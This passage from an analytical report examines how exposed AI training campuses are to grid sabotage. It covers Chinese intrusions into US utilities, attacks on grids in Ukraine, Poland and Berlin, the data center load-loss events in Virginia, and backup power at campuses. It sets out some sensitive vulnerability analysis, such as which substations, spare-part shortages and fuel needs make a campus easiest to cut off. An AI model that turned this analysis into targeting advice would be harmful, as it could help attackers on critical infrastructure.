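A separate Chinese operation came to light in August 2026. The Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a group that they say worked through a front company in Nanjing. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that court records list power companies among the targets. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that QTFY broke into three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024. Officials describe the operation as espionage, and QTFY may not have breached the power companies it targeted. The case adds evidence that Chinese hackers are interested in power companies, but none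 that they are preparing to turn off the power.

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China denies any part in the Volt Typhoon intrusions and calls the story politically motivated disinformation. A foreign ministry spokesman called the American accusations extremely irresponsible and accused the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself, according to *FBI*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. Joint findings by US agencies and separate work by Microsoft, Dragos and Lumen contradict China's denial. These agencies and companies are all American, but the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies also signed the 2024 advisory.

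The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Speaking to officials of the outgoing Biden administration, they reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans took them as both an admission and a warning. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and one side's account of the remarks, which is weaker evidence than an outright admission.

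The link to Taiwan fits what American officials say about the campaign's purpose. At a House hearing in December 2025, Zach Tudor of the Idaho National Laboratory said that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups were preparing destructive attacks for a conflict over Taiwan, according to Utility Dive. US authorities also told The Record that the aim is to slow the mobilization of American forces.

If China is keeping this access for a war, using it to stop a training run would put a military asset at risk. An outage would lead utilities across the country to search for intruders, and China could lose footholds that took years to build, possibly in exchange for delaying one developer by a few days. A government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence might accept that loss, but the loss rarely appears in arguments for MAIM as a drawback of sabotage.

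### Whether anyone chose utilities because of AI

Officials and researchers cite war, panic and intelligence gathering as reasons for the choice of targets. CISA and its partners refer to a potential major crisis or conflict with the United States, and The Record reports evidence found on Guam and near other military bases. None of them mentions AI campuses as a reason for breaking into a utility, and neither do Dragos's press release and slides.

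The public evidence doesn't rule out that China entered some utilities because they supply AI campuses. Most victims are unnamed, and nobody knows how many there are. US officials told The Record that any number they gave would probably be an underestimate. Even a full list of names might not show why China chose each utility, because one that serves both a military base and an AI campus would be worth entering for either reason. Some of the intrusions began around 2019, long before anyone had built a gigawatt AI campus, but access that China gained for other purposes could later become useful against a campus that the utility supplies.

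### Chinese-made inverters and transformers

A manufacturer could have access to a utility's equipment without breaking in, because the utility buys and installs the manufacturer's products. At *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), an event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, participants discussed how much of the current American energy build-out relies on Chinese supplies. The organizers describe the United States as "deeply dependent on China" for the tools this build-out requires, while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on batteries, power electronics and the software that runs them.

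The best-known suspicion concerns inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. China makes most of them. The American Security Project, a think tank, writes that in May 2025 US experts found undocumented communication modules and radios in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. It calls them back doors and warns that someone could use them to bypass a utility's firewalls and switch the equipment off.

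The experts found undocumented hardware but have not shown that it was meant for sabotage. A manufacturer might include a radio for remote maintenance, or use a standard circuit board that happens to have one, and leave it out of the manual. To show that a module was there for sabotage, an investigator would need more evidence, such as hidden code that waits for a shutdown command. Utilities still have good reason to object to radios they weren't told about, whatever the purpose.

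Even a working back door in many inverters would be poorly suited to attacking one campus. Switching the inverters off together would cut solar and battery power across a whole region, and would affect the campus only if the grid became unstable or failed. A campus with its own solar panels or large batteries is more directly exposed, because the suspect inverters would be on its own site.

The evidence on transformers is thinner. In *Testimony Before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, his own summary of what he told the commission, Miller argues that Chinese transformers, load tap changers (which adjust a transformer's voltage), battery systems and monitoring devices often have risks in their built-in software and the ability to receive remote updates. This is a general warning about these products, not a report that anyone found tampering inside a transformer.

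The core and windings of a transformer contain no computer, so any back door would have to be in the electronics attached to them. A utility can replace those electronics much faster than it can replace the transformer. An outage would be long only if the tampering ruined the transformer before the protective devices disconnected it.

On August 26, 2026, the day of the QTFY seizures, the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid. According to The Blaze's opinion column *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), the order lets the government restrict purchases that pose an unacceptable security risk, and identify, isolate, monitor or replace vulnerable parts already in use. The government can use these powers without proving that any particular device contains a back door. If it orders utilities to replace Chinese transformers,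 the utilities will compete with new AI campuses for scarce transformers.

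## Attacks that have cut electricity

Volt Typhoon has spent years inside American utilities, but nobody has shown that it ever turned off the power. Russian military hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine, hackers have stopped a power plant's turbine in Poland, and people with guns or firebombs have cut electricity in North Carolina and Berlin. Most of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from Europe because the United States had still avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, as McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*.

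These cases show how long power outages last after an attack and what determines their length. They provide little evidence about how an attack would affect computing, because data centers have backup power.

| Attack | Means | Who lost electricity | For how long | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyber | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Utilities still restricted after power returned |
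| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cyber | Part of the city and nearby areas | About 75 minutes | Not reported |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Cyber | Not disclosed | Less than a day | Not disclosed |
| Poland, December 2025 | Cyber | No customers reported | One turbine, briefly | Not reported |
| Metcalf, California, 2013 | Gunfire | No blackout | – | 27 days |
| Moore County, North Carolina, 2022 | Gunfire | About 45,000 people | Nearly 5 days | Not reported |
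| Berlin, January 2026 | Arson | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | 4 to 5 days for most | Temporary repair in about 4 days |

### Ukraine's blackouts lasted hours

In December 2015 hackers broke into the systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, opened breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The longest outages lasted six hours, according to SecurityWeek. The US government attributes this attack, and another a year later, to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. An American team that included CISA went to interview the companies. It could not examine the technical evidence, but the accounts it collected agreed with one another. The hackers had also erased files that the companies needed for recovery, and the companies were still working under restrictions when the team reported, well after power was restored.

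The 2016 attack used software that opened the breakers at a single transmission substation outside Kyiv at a preset time. *Industroyer*, a case entry from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), puts the loss at a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption at that moment. International Business Times reported at the time, in *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*, that the acting head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, said his engineers switched to manual control, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter. Humphreys (2024) writes in *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, a study for the US Congress, that there were no reports of major outages in 2016. He and CCDCOE probably differ only over what counts as major.

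The power came back quickly because the equipment still worked. A breaker is a large switch, and opening it does not damage it. The utility can send a crew to the substation, take the breaker off remote control so that the intruder cannot open it again, and close it by hand. Most of the delay comes from working out what has happened, getting people to the site and bringing the lines back in a safe order. Humphreys notes that the Ukrainian crews in 2016 restored power without a full view of their own system, which put the equipment at risk. A more cautious utility might have taken longer.

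The attackers may have wanted to do much more than cut power for an hour. Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, reanalyzed the 2016 attack and concluded that they had hoped to cause a wider outage and physical destruction, according to SecurityWeek. Mistakes in their software helped to prevent this. If they had destroyed the equipment, closing a breaker would not have restored power, and the outage would have lasted until the equipment was repaired. Humphreys attributes Ukraine's resilience to manual control, long experience of Russian methods and foreign help, but also to the attackers' errors and some luck.

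The GRU's later attacks were no more effective than its earlier ones. In April 2022 it attacked a regional utility, affecting nine substations, but the Ukrainians detected and stopped the attack. In October 2022 Sandworm, a hacking group linked to the GRU, caused an unplanned outage while Russian missiles were striking infrastructure across the country. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues investigated that attack for Mandiant, Google's security unit, and describe it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023). Mandiant did not disclose the utility or the extent of the outage, as SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant* (2023) notes. SC Media reports that the intruders had probably been inside since June and that the outage lasted less than a day.

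The group had about four months of access and caused an outage of less than a day, even though it had been attacking this grid since 2015. It was also at war with the victim and had little reason to worry about retaliation. An attacker planning to stop an American AI campus in peacetime would have more to lose and probably less experience with the equipment.

### Poland and Britain: power plants as targets

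On December 29, 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy computers and control devices at Polish energy companies. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, and the grid companies lost contact with the farms. The farms kept producing electricity because the damaged devices carried readings and instructions, not the current itself. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the destructive program.

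CERT Polska disclosed in August 2026 that the attackers had also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, and stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system (*Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, 2026). Staff reacted quickly, the outage was short and the heating stayed on. Investigators then needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. For a plant that serves one big customer, such an investigation could be the slowest part of the recovery, because an operator who does not know how an intruder got in cannot be sure the intruder is gone.

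CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to the wind and solar farms to interrupt their output, but losing all 30 would not have destabilized the Polish grid. A national grid can absorb such a loss because it has many other plants. The same attack would matter more to a data center campus that got all its power from one of those farms.

In a similar British case from July 2026, a cyberattack reportedly shut down a small power generator for four days, longer than any of the Ukrainian outages above. The Irish Times (2026), following the Sunday Telegraph, described the hackers as linked to Iran. Envirotec (2026) reports that the government has not publicly blamed Iran, and that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "tiny" generator and said that "nobody lost power". The reports do not explain why the shutdown lasted four days. The operator may have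 had no reason to hurry, since the grid was replacing the lost output.

Investigators disagree about who attacked Poland. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB, while Dragos and the security company ESET attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a different group. Such disagreement helps an attacker who fears retaliation, at least for a while. It would help less if the attack had stopped an American AI project, since few governments would have both the ability and the motive to do that.

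### What a $100 billion blackout would take

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage, the level it treats as a national catastrophe. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

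A rough calculation supports this. A blackout that left 100 million people without power for 168 hours would total 16.8 billion person-hours. If all 225,000 Ukrainian customers who lost power in 2015 had been without it for the full six hours, the total would be 1.35 million customer-hours, or about 4 million person-hours if every customer was a household of three. The hypothetical blackout is therefore 4,000 to 12,000 times as large.

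GovAI considers two ways to get there. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or could set off a cascading blackout and then stop operators from restarting the grid. In a cascading blackout, one failure overloads the neighboring lines and plants until they disconnect too. GovAI finds no single technical obstacle that rules out either approach. It thinks operational capacity limits the attacker, who would need enough skilled people and organization to combine very different capabilities against dozens or hundreds of targets. The strongest states may already have that capacity, but GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside a conflict.

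The limit on capacity protects a single campus much less than it protects the country. To stop one campus, an attacker has to cut only a few connections, not black out 100 million people. GovAI judges attacks that cause $10 billion in damage to be qualitatively easier. But to reach Delaney's six-month threshold, an attacker would have to disconnect many campuses at about the same time, probably in the territories of several utilities, and keep them all disconnected. That would pose much the same coordination problem that GovAI describes.

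The prospect of retaliation would not go away just because the attacker blacked out one company instead of a large part of the country.

### Guns, arson and missiles

People with simple weapons have kept the power off for longer than the hackers have. In December 2022, attackers shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 people lost power for nearly five days, according to *Interdependency*, an article on utility and data center security in the homeland security magazine HSToday. If the outage lasted that long for all of them, the loss was about 5 million person-hours, more than even a generous estimate for the largest cyberattack on a grid. One person died, and the authorities ruled the death a homicide.

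In a larger attack early on January 3, 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge that carried power cables across a canal in southwest Berlin. The fire destroyed or damaged five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables, according to heise online's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that those who lost power included about 100,000 people in 45,000 households, more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes. The outage was Berlin's longest since 1945 and came in freezing weather. The city declared a major emergency, soldiers joined the relief work, and officials promised to pay for hotel rooms.

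The grid company had reconnected about 10,000 households by that Sunday, according to European Pravda's *How terrorists cut off Berlin's power and the lessons to learn* (2026). DW (2026) reported that two-thirds of the households still had no electricity on Monday. A temporary repair was ready on January 7, although European Pravda reports that most customers waited until January 8 for power.

A far-left group called Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility, and the police considered the claim authentic. In a 2,500-word pamphlet, the group criticized fossil fuels, said it had meant to hit some of Berlin's wealthiest districts, and linked the fire to energy-hungry AI data centers, according to Transformers Magazine's *Militants claim arson attack on Berlin grid*. BeBeez's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026) quotes the group calling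 the fire an "act of self-defence and international solidarity". Brussels Signal's *German group that claimed to be behind Berlin blackout denies Russian involvement* (2026) reports that the group denied in a second statement that a foreign state was behind the attack.

At least one group has cut a city's power and given data centers as one of its reasons, but it attacked the general supply of a residential area. An attacker trying to stop a particular data center would need to find out how that building gets its electricity, and the group did not claim to have done this in its statement, as reported. The fire is much better evidence of hostility to data centers than of an ability to turn one off. RazomUA's *Berlin blackout* (2026), a brief Ukrainian account, reports that an earlier fire, on high-voltage pylons, left large parts of Berlin without power on September 9, 2025, but does not connect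 it to AI.

According to HSToday, police have charged nobody over the Metcalf or Moore County attacks. They have caught others before they could attack, including two people who planned to shoot at up to five substations around Baltimore in 2023 and a man who planned to attack substations with a drone in 2024. The two unsolved cases suggest that a small team can attack a substation without being caught. A foreign government could not count on that if the attack stopped a major AI project, because far more investigators, including intelligence agencies, would look for those responsible.

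Russia's missile and drone strikes on Ukraine are the heaviest physical attacks on any grid in these years. Humphreys counts nearly 600 attacks on electricity infrastructure in the first year of the full-scale invasion, most of them on transmission and distribution equipment. By early 2023, Russia had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in territory that Ukraine controlled. The grid did not collapse, but the average household spent a total of five weeks without electricity between October 10 and the end of December 2022, more than 40 percent of that period.

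Russia resumed the campaign, and its attacks were still cutting power in 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that parts of Ukraine, including Kyiv, were without power for 17 hours or more a day that winter. In mid-January, demand was 18 GW, but the system could supply only about 11 GW.

No cyberattack has come close to this, but the campaign took hundreds of missiles and drones a year, during an open war. An AI campus in such a country might fare better or worse than the average household, since the government decides who gets the remaining electricity. Humphreys writes that big industrial companies with undamaged production lines had to cut output because there was not enough power, and a 1 GW campus would have used about a tenth of what Ukraine could supply in January 2026.

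### Why Metcalf caused no blackout

In April 2013 attackers fired rifles at the Metcalf substation, which helps supply Silicon Valley, and damaged 17 high-voltage transformers. That was far more damage to costly equipment than in Moore County, but it caused no blackout. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that grid operators rerouted power around the substation and asked power plants in Silicon Valley to produce more. Repairs took 27 days.

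This was possible because a transmission grid can deliver power to most places by more than one route, and planners leave spare capacity so that the remaining lines can take over when a line or transformer fails. When Metcalf went down, its electricity took other paths, and the local plants reduced the load on those paths. It also helped that the attack came on an April night, when people use relatively little electricity. On a hot afternoon the other lines would have been carrying more, and operators might have had to disconnect some customers.

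Moore County and Berlin had fewer alternative ways to supply electricity. The attackers in Moore County hit two substations, and evidently no other substation could supply the area in their place. In Berlin, many cables crossed the canal on the same bridge, so one fire damaged all of them. The grid company still reconnected some districts long before the repair was finished, presumably by switching them to other cables.

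A large campus can benefit from rerouting if the damage is elsewhere on the grid. If attackers disabled a distant substation, power would reach the campus by another path, as it reached Silicon Valley in 2013. If they disabled the substation that supplies the campus, the rest of the grid could have plenty of electricity but no way to deliver it there. Nearby customers might not notice, because local lines can often feed a few streets from another direction. But a typical local distribution line carries around 10 MW, so a 1 GW campus would need about a hundred of them, and no utility has that many spare lines leading to one place.

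A second connection would help if it could carry the whole load and the attacker did not hit both. Attackers do sometimes hit two places in one night, as they did in Moore County. But each additional connection requires a larger attack, which is easier to detect in advance, and one person could no longer cut the power by damaging one site.

Rerouting can also work against a campus. After serious damage upstream, grid operators may have enough capacity for the area's homes and hospitals but not for a campus that draws another gigawatt. They would sooner ask the campus to switch to its generators than disconnect tens of thousands of households. An attacker could therefore interrupt a campus's grid supply without attacking its substation, but he could not be sure of the outcome, and the operators would probably reconnect the campus as soon as they had power to spare.

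### How long repairs take

How long an outage lasts depends mostly on what the attacker broke. Utilities often replace lines, cables and small pole-mounted transformers after storms, so they keep the parts and crews to do it. The Berlin grid company took about four days to complete its temporary repair after the attack destroyed or damaged fifteen cables. Large power transformers are harder to replace because few factories make them.

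HSToday, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that high-voltage transformers and gas turbines can take two to five years to be delivered. An attack would cause an outage that long only if the utility could neither repair the damaged machine nor find a substitute. The attack at Metcalf damaged 17 transformers but did not destroy them, and the substation was working again after 27 days.

Spares shorten the wait. Humphreys attributes the survival of Ukraine's grid partly to stockpiles of spare equipment and partly to modernization before the invasion. Russia seems to have understood the importance of spares, because it also struck the factories that made replacement parts. Foreign donors could not replace everything from their own warehouses, because much of the Ukrainian grid uses Soviet-era designs that few companies still produce.

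American utilities have programs for sharing spare transformers. Under the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which the industry set up in 2006, members keep a certain number of transformers and must sell them to a member that loses its own in a terrorist attack, once the president has declared an emergency. Grid Assurance stores transformers for utilities that pay a subscription. These schemes suit an attack on a few substations but would run short if many utilities needed the same kind of transformer at once. A spare is also useful only if its voltage and capacity fit the site. Even when the right one is available, moving and connecting it may take weeks, because a large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons.

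The federal government has done less. In the 2021 infrastructure act, Congress told the Department of Energy to study whether the country should stockpile large transformers. Humphreys reports that in 2023 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the department had set neither clear objectives nor a timetable for this work. He also points out that American exercises usually start with an undamaged grid, whereas Ukrainian operators have had to repair new damage on top of old.

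A campus that owns its substation may be outside the utilities' schemes for sharing spare transformers, but it can buy its own spare. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, sometimes more than ten million, while a gigawatt campus costs tens of billions, so a spare adds well under a tenth of one percent to the bill. The spare has to be ordered years ahead and stored where an attack on the substation would not reach it. A campus with a spare would probably recover from the loss of a transformer in weeks, while one without a spare could wait years if no utility could lend a match.

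## How data centers in Northern Virginia rode out a grid fault

The length of a grid repair matters to a cluster only if the cluster stops when the grid does, and a data center with working batteries and generators can keep computing while the utility repairs its lines. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, and three times since 2024 a disturbance on its grid has made many of them switch to backup power almost at once. Investigators have described two of these events in detail. Both began with an equipment failure rather than an attack, so they provide no evidence about access, but they help test the second premise, that losing the supply stops the computing.

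### July 22, 2026

At 7:56 that morning a high-voltage transmission line failed mechanically, apparently because of an installation fault. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the sequence of events for PJM, the grid operator, and preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. Protective equipment disconnected the line as it should, within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or at most a twentieth of a second. It then tried several times to reconnect the line, because many faults clear by themselves. The line was still broken, so each attempt disturbed the voltage again.

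About 24 seconds after the first fault, data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. With less current flowing through the lines, the voltage rose. About a minute after the first group disconnected, other data centers drawing 1,099 MW did the same in response to the high voltage.

PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two waves. Some of the first group may have returned before the second group left. An early TechCrunch article, which Сизов (2026) published in Ukrainian as *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом*, describes a slight recovery between the two drops, which would fit this explanation. The article's figure of 3.1 GW in about 30 seconds covers roughly the first wave.

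PJM's total demand fell by 3.8 percent, and the frequency of the current, which should stay at 60 hertz, rose to 60.092. Operators told power plants to produce less and switched equipment to bring the voltage down. Within nine minutes, the balance between supply and demand was back inside its limit, well within the 30 minutes the federal standard allows. Tim McLaughlin of Reuters quotes the head of Ting Labs, which has sensors in many homes, as saying the grid took about ten minutes to stabilize fully. The company's customers in Northern Virginia saw lights flicker and heard noises from their refrigerators and air conditioners. Nobody reported a blackout, and the data centers were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

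The first of the three events, on July 10, 2024, was smaller but kept data centers off the grid longer. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes six short faults on one line in 82 seconds, again with repeated attempts to reconnect it. Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, but for less than a tenth of a second each time. About 1,500 MW of load left the grid, and about 1,260 MW of it stayed off for hours. A loss of similar size followed in February 2025.

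| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Time for the grid to settle | About 4 minutes (frequency) | About 9 minutes (supply and demand) |
| Return of the data centers | Hours for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

### From the batteries to the generators and back

In 2024 the data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected all of this load, and they worked as their owners had configured them.

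A UPS continuously measures the incoming voltage and switches the computers to its batteries within a fraction of a cycle when the voltage leaves the range that the equipment can tolerate. Some sites have large units of 2 to 5 MW that each serve a whole section of the building, while others have a small unit in every rack. If the grid voltage recovers within milliseconds, the UPS normally returns the load to the grid automatically, and the grid operator sees only a brief drop in demand.

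If the voltage does not recover, the generators start and take over from the batteries. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning for the few seconds a diesel engine takes to start.

Many data centers stayed on backup power in 2024 even though each voltage dip ended almost at once. One reason is that staff usually have to switch flywheel systems back to the grid by hand. The more important reason, according to NERC, is a control scheme that counts disturbances. After several in a short time, it moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it. The repeated attempts to restore the broken line triggered this scheme at many sites at the same time.

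PJM's engineers think the data centers are too sensitive. Baxtel reports that Ed Baine, who runs Dominion's utilities, said the company normally expects them to get through such disturbances without switching to backup. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, disagrees. Writing for himself in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, he blames a lack of coordination between the utility's protective controls and its customers'. The cautious settings make sense for data center operators, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and a rack losing power can be expensive.

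None of these events lasted long enough to test the fuel supply. Data centers commonly store enough diesel for a day or two and then depend on deliveries. A diesel generator burns very roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a campus that draws 1 GW would need about 1.7 million gallons a day, or nearly 190 large tanker trucks. If only the campus has lost its grid connection, nearby fuel depots and roads work as usual, and getting enough fuel is mostly a matter of contracts and money. In a regional blackout, the depots may lack power for their own pumps, and hospitals and water utilities will want the same fuel, so a backup system that works perfectly for a few hours could still fail on the third day.

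### Did the computing continue?

NERC spoke to the data centers' owners and established that the load lost in 2024 had moved to backup power. PJM and Dominion report the same for July 2026. The equipment is meant to keep a facility running during such a transfer, and Savalia writes that the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

Most of the computing therefore probably continued, but a few transfers could have failed. Savalia describes how a transfer normally goes, not what happened in particular buildings. PJM and Dominion measured electricity at the grid connection, so PJM's data might not show a failure that stopped one hall. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 separate points where data centers lost grid load in 2024. If each had a 1 percent chance of a failed transfer (an invented figure, for illustration), the chance of at least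 one failure would have been about 45 percent.

A second reason for caution is that the grid was available throughout, apart from the dips, and the data centers disconnected by choice. If a generator had failed to start, staff could have switched back to grid power within minutes. They could not do that after an attack on the campus's own substation.

### Why an AI training campus may differ

Dominion's slides repeat a well-known claim that Northern Virginia's data centers handle 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. The number is hard to verify, but much of the load there certainly serves customers who expect no interruptions. The individual losses in 2024 were small, between 2 and 85 MW each. A 1 GW training campus differs from these data centers both in size and in how much it needs uninterrupted service.

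A cloud provider that fails to process a bank's payments may lose the bank as a customer, but a company training a model can restart from a checkpoint, and some operators accept the risk of an interruption to save the cost of generators. For these operators, the Virginia events are reassuring only about short disturbances. Batteries alone could keep a cluster running through dips like those of 2024, but not through an hour without grid power. Generators for half the halls would not help much if a single training run needed every hall.

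Cryptocurrency mines may be a closer match for a campus of this kind, since they too can stop and restart without losing much. Mughees and colleagues report 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which such sites cut their demand by more than 100 MW after grid disturbances. The sites cut between about 17 and 95 percent of the power they had been drawing. Those figures don't separate sites that stopped from any that had backup, but they show that a large computing load can drop almost to zero after a routine disturbance.

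Some new campuses will have more protection than the Virginia sites. ON.energy, which sells battery systems, told TechCrunch that it was installing 3 GW of them across four campuses, according to Сизов. The systems sit between the grid and the entire campus, so they protect the chillers as well as the servers. This description comes from the vendor, but the design addresses a real gap, because chillers can trip on a voltage dip that the servers survive.

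Knowing how much AI training load has backup generators would settle much of this argument, and an attacker would want to know it too. Even grid operators know little about how data centers respond to a fault. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC reviewed about 33,000 MW of operating data centers and found that grid models could not predict the behavior of 77 percent of that load.

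### When too many data centers leave at once

Even a successful switch to backup power can cause problems for other grid users. Power plants cannot reduce their output as fast as a UPS can remove a building's demand, so for a while supply exceeds demand, and both frequency and voltage rise. Plants already running at minimum output cannot reduce it further. If the disturbance became large enough, plants would disconnect to prevent equipment damage, and the surplus could turn into a shortage.

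WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) quotes a warning that the system is now at risk of being "crashed from the load side". The second wave in July 2026 was a small example of how such a crash might begin, because the first group of data centers caused the second group to leave the grid by leaving it themselves.

Smolaks (2026), in *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes*, written for the Uptime Institute, an organization that rates data center reliability, says the failure threatened to destabilize the largest grid region in the United States. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. The evidence on frequency supports PJM, because frequency rose by less than a tenth of a hertz and stayed far below 61.2 hertz, the upper limit of the range in which PJM's proposed rules would require data centers to run indefinitely. The growth in the size of these losses is more worrying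 than this event. The loss was two and a half times as large as the one in 2024, and more load could have disconnected, since Dominion puts the combined peak demand of its two main data center areas in Northern Virginia at about 6,400 MW.

An attacker who caused a fault near a group of data centers might therefore disturb the electricity supply of millions of people, and so provoke the victim, without stopping the computing.

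A single data center campus can also cause unstable demand. Dominion traced a persistent oscillation on its lines, at about 15 cycles a second, to one campus, according to Mughees and colleagues.

Grid operators sometimes want data centers to stop drawing power from the grid, but at a time the operators choose. Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reported that during a severe cold snap in January 2026, the US energy secretary authorized PJM to direct data centers, factories and other large sites to start their backup generators so that households and hospitals could have the electricity. If a campus without generators received such an instruction after an attack, it would have to reduce its computing.

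### Rules for staying connected

Regulators now want data centers to stay connected to the grid during short faults. Texas acted first, when its utility commission approved mandatory ride-through requirements on July 9, 2026. They took effect on August 1. By November, the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs ON.energy, which benefits from such rules.

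The federal rules are slower. On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centers and other computing loads by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The first standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more with a high-voltage connection (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They mainly cover connection requirements and the data planners need for their models. They don't set a minimum for ride-through, but NERC expects to add one in 2027.

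PJM has already drafted its own rules. *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, would require large sites to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when voltage falls below half of normal, and longer for shallower dips. Once the voltage recovers, a site would have two seconds to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier demand. The draft also restricts the counting schemes. A site that needs one would have to stay connected through at least six disturbances in 90 seconds, just enough to cover a repeat of July 2024. Existing sites would normally get at least a year to comply, but PJM could give a site 90 days or less if it was endangering the grid. In November, NERC and PJM submitted proposals to FERC (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

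These rules protect the grid from the data centers, but their effect on computing is less clear. Savalia points out that riding through a fault lets the disturbance reach further into the building than most designs now allow. PJM's draft also lets cooling equipment trip during the deepest dips. The rules still let a site switch to its generators when the grid has actually failed, so backup power would remain available after an attack on the supply.

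### How often this happens by accident

Failures of this kind are common enough that sabotage would be an unlikely first explanation. The 26 Texas events averaged one every five or six weeks. Savalia reports that NERC counted two data center losses of more than 1 GW in the United States in 2025 alone, and many more above 100 MW. These figures count load leaving the grid, and most of the events may not have stopped any computing.

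Fires and power failures inside data centers have also become more frequent, doubling since 2024 in one industry register, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. But the number of data centers has grown quickly, so the risk at any one site has risen less, if at all.

A saboteur could benefit from this background for a few days, because engineers would first look for a worn part or a wrong setting. He could not rely on it for long, since within about two weeks of the July 2026 fault, Dominion had examined the broken line, found an apparent cause and checked similar connections on the same line.

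## Campuses that generate their own power

The data centers in Northern Virginia run their generators only in emergencies and can count on the grid coming back. Some newer AI campuses run their own gas power plants day and night, and at least one appears to have no grid connection. An intruder in a utility's control room may be unable to stop such a campus. But the campus depends on a steady supply of gas and on its own plant, whose turbines are hard to replace.

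### Three campuses in late 2026

Three projects of roughly a gigawatt or more get their electricity in different ways. Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by the cloud company Oracle, has both a gas plant and a grid connection. Colossus 2, on the Tennessee-Mississippi border, seems to run separately from the grid. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana will take its power from the grid, while the local utility adds gas plants at Meta's expense.

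| | Stargate Abilene | Colossus 2 | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in late 2026 | Running, last quarter unconfirmed | Running and growing | Under construction |
| Power for computing equipment (estimate) | 824 MW | 946 MW | None yet, 1,632 MW planned for 2028 |
| Generation | Gas turbines, 360 MW in the first permit | Gas turbines and batteries, about 1,300 MW | Ten gas plants planned, over 7,000 MW |
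| Connection | Own plant and grid | Apparently islanded | Grid |

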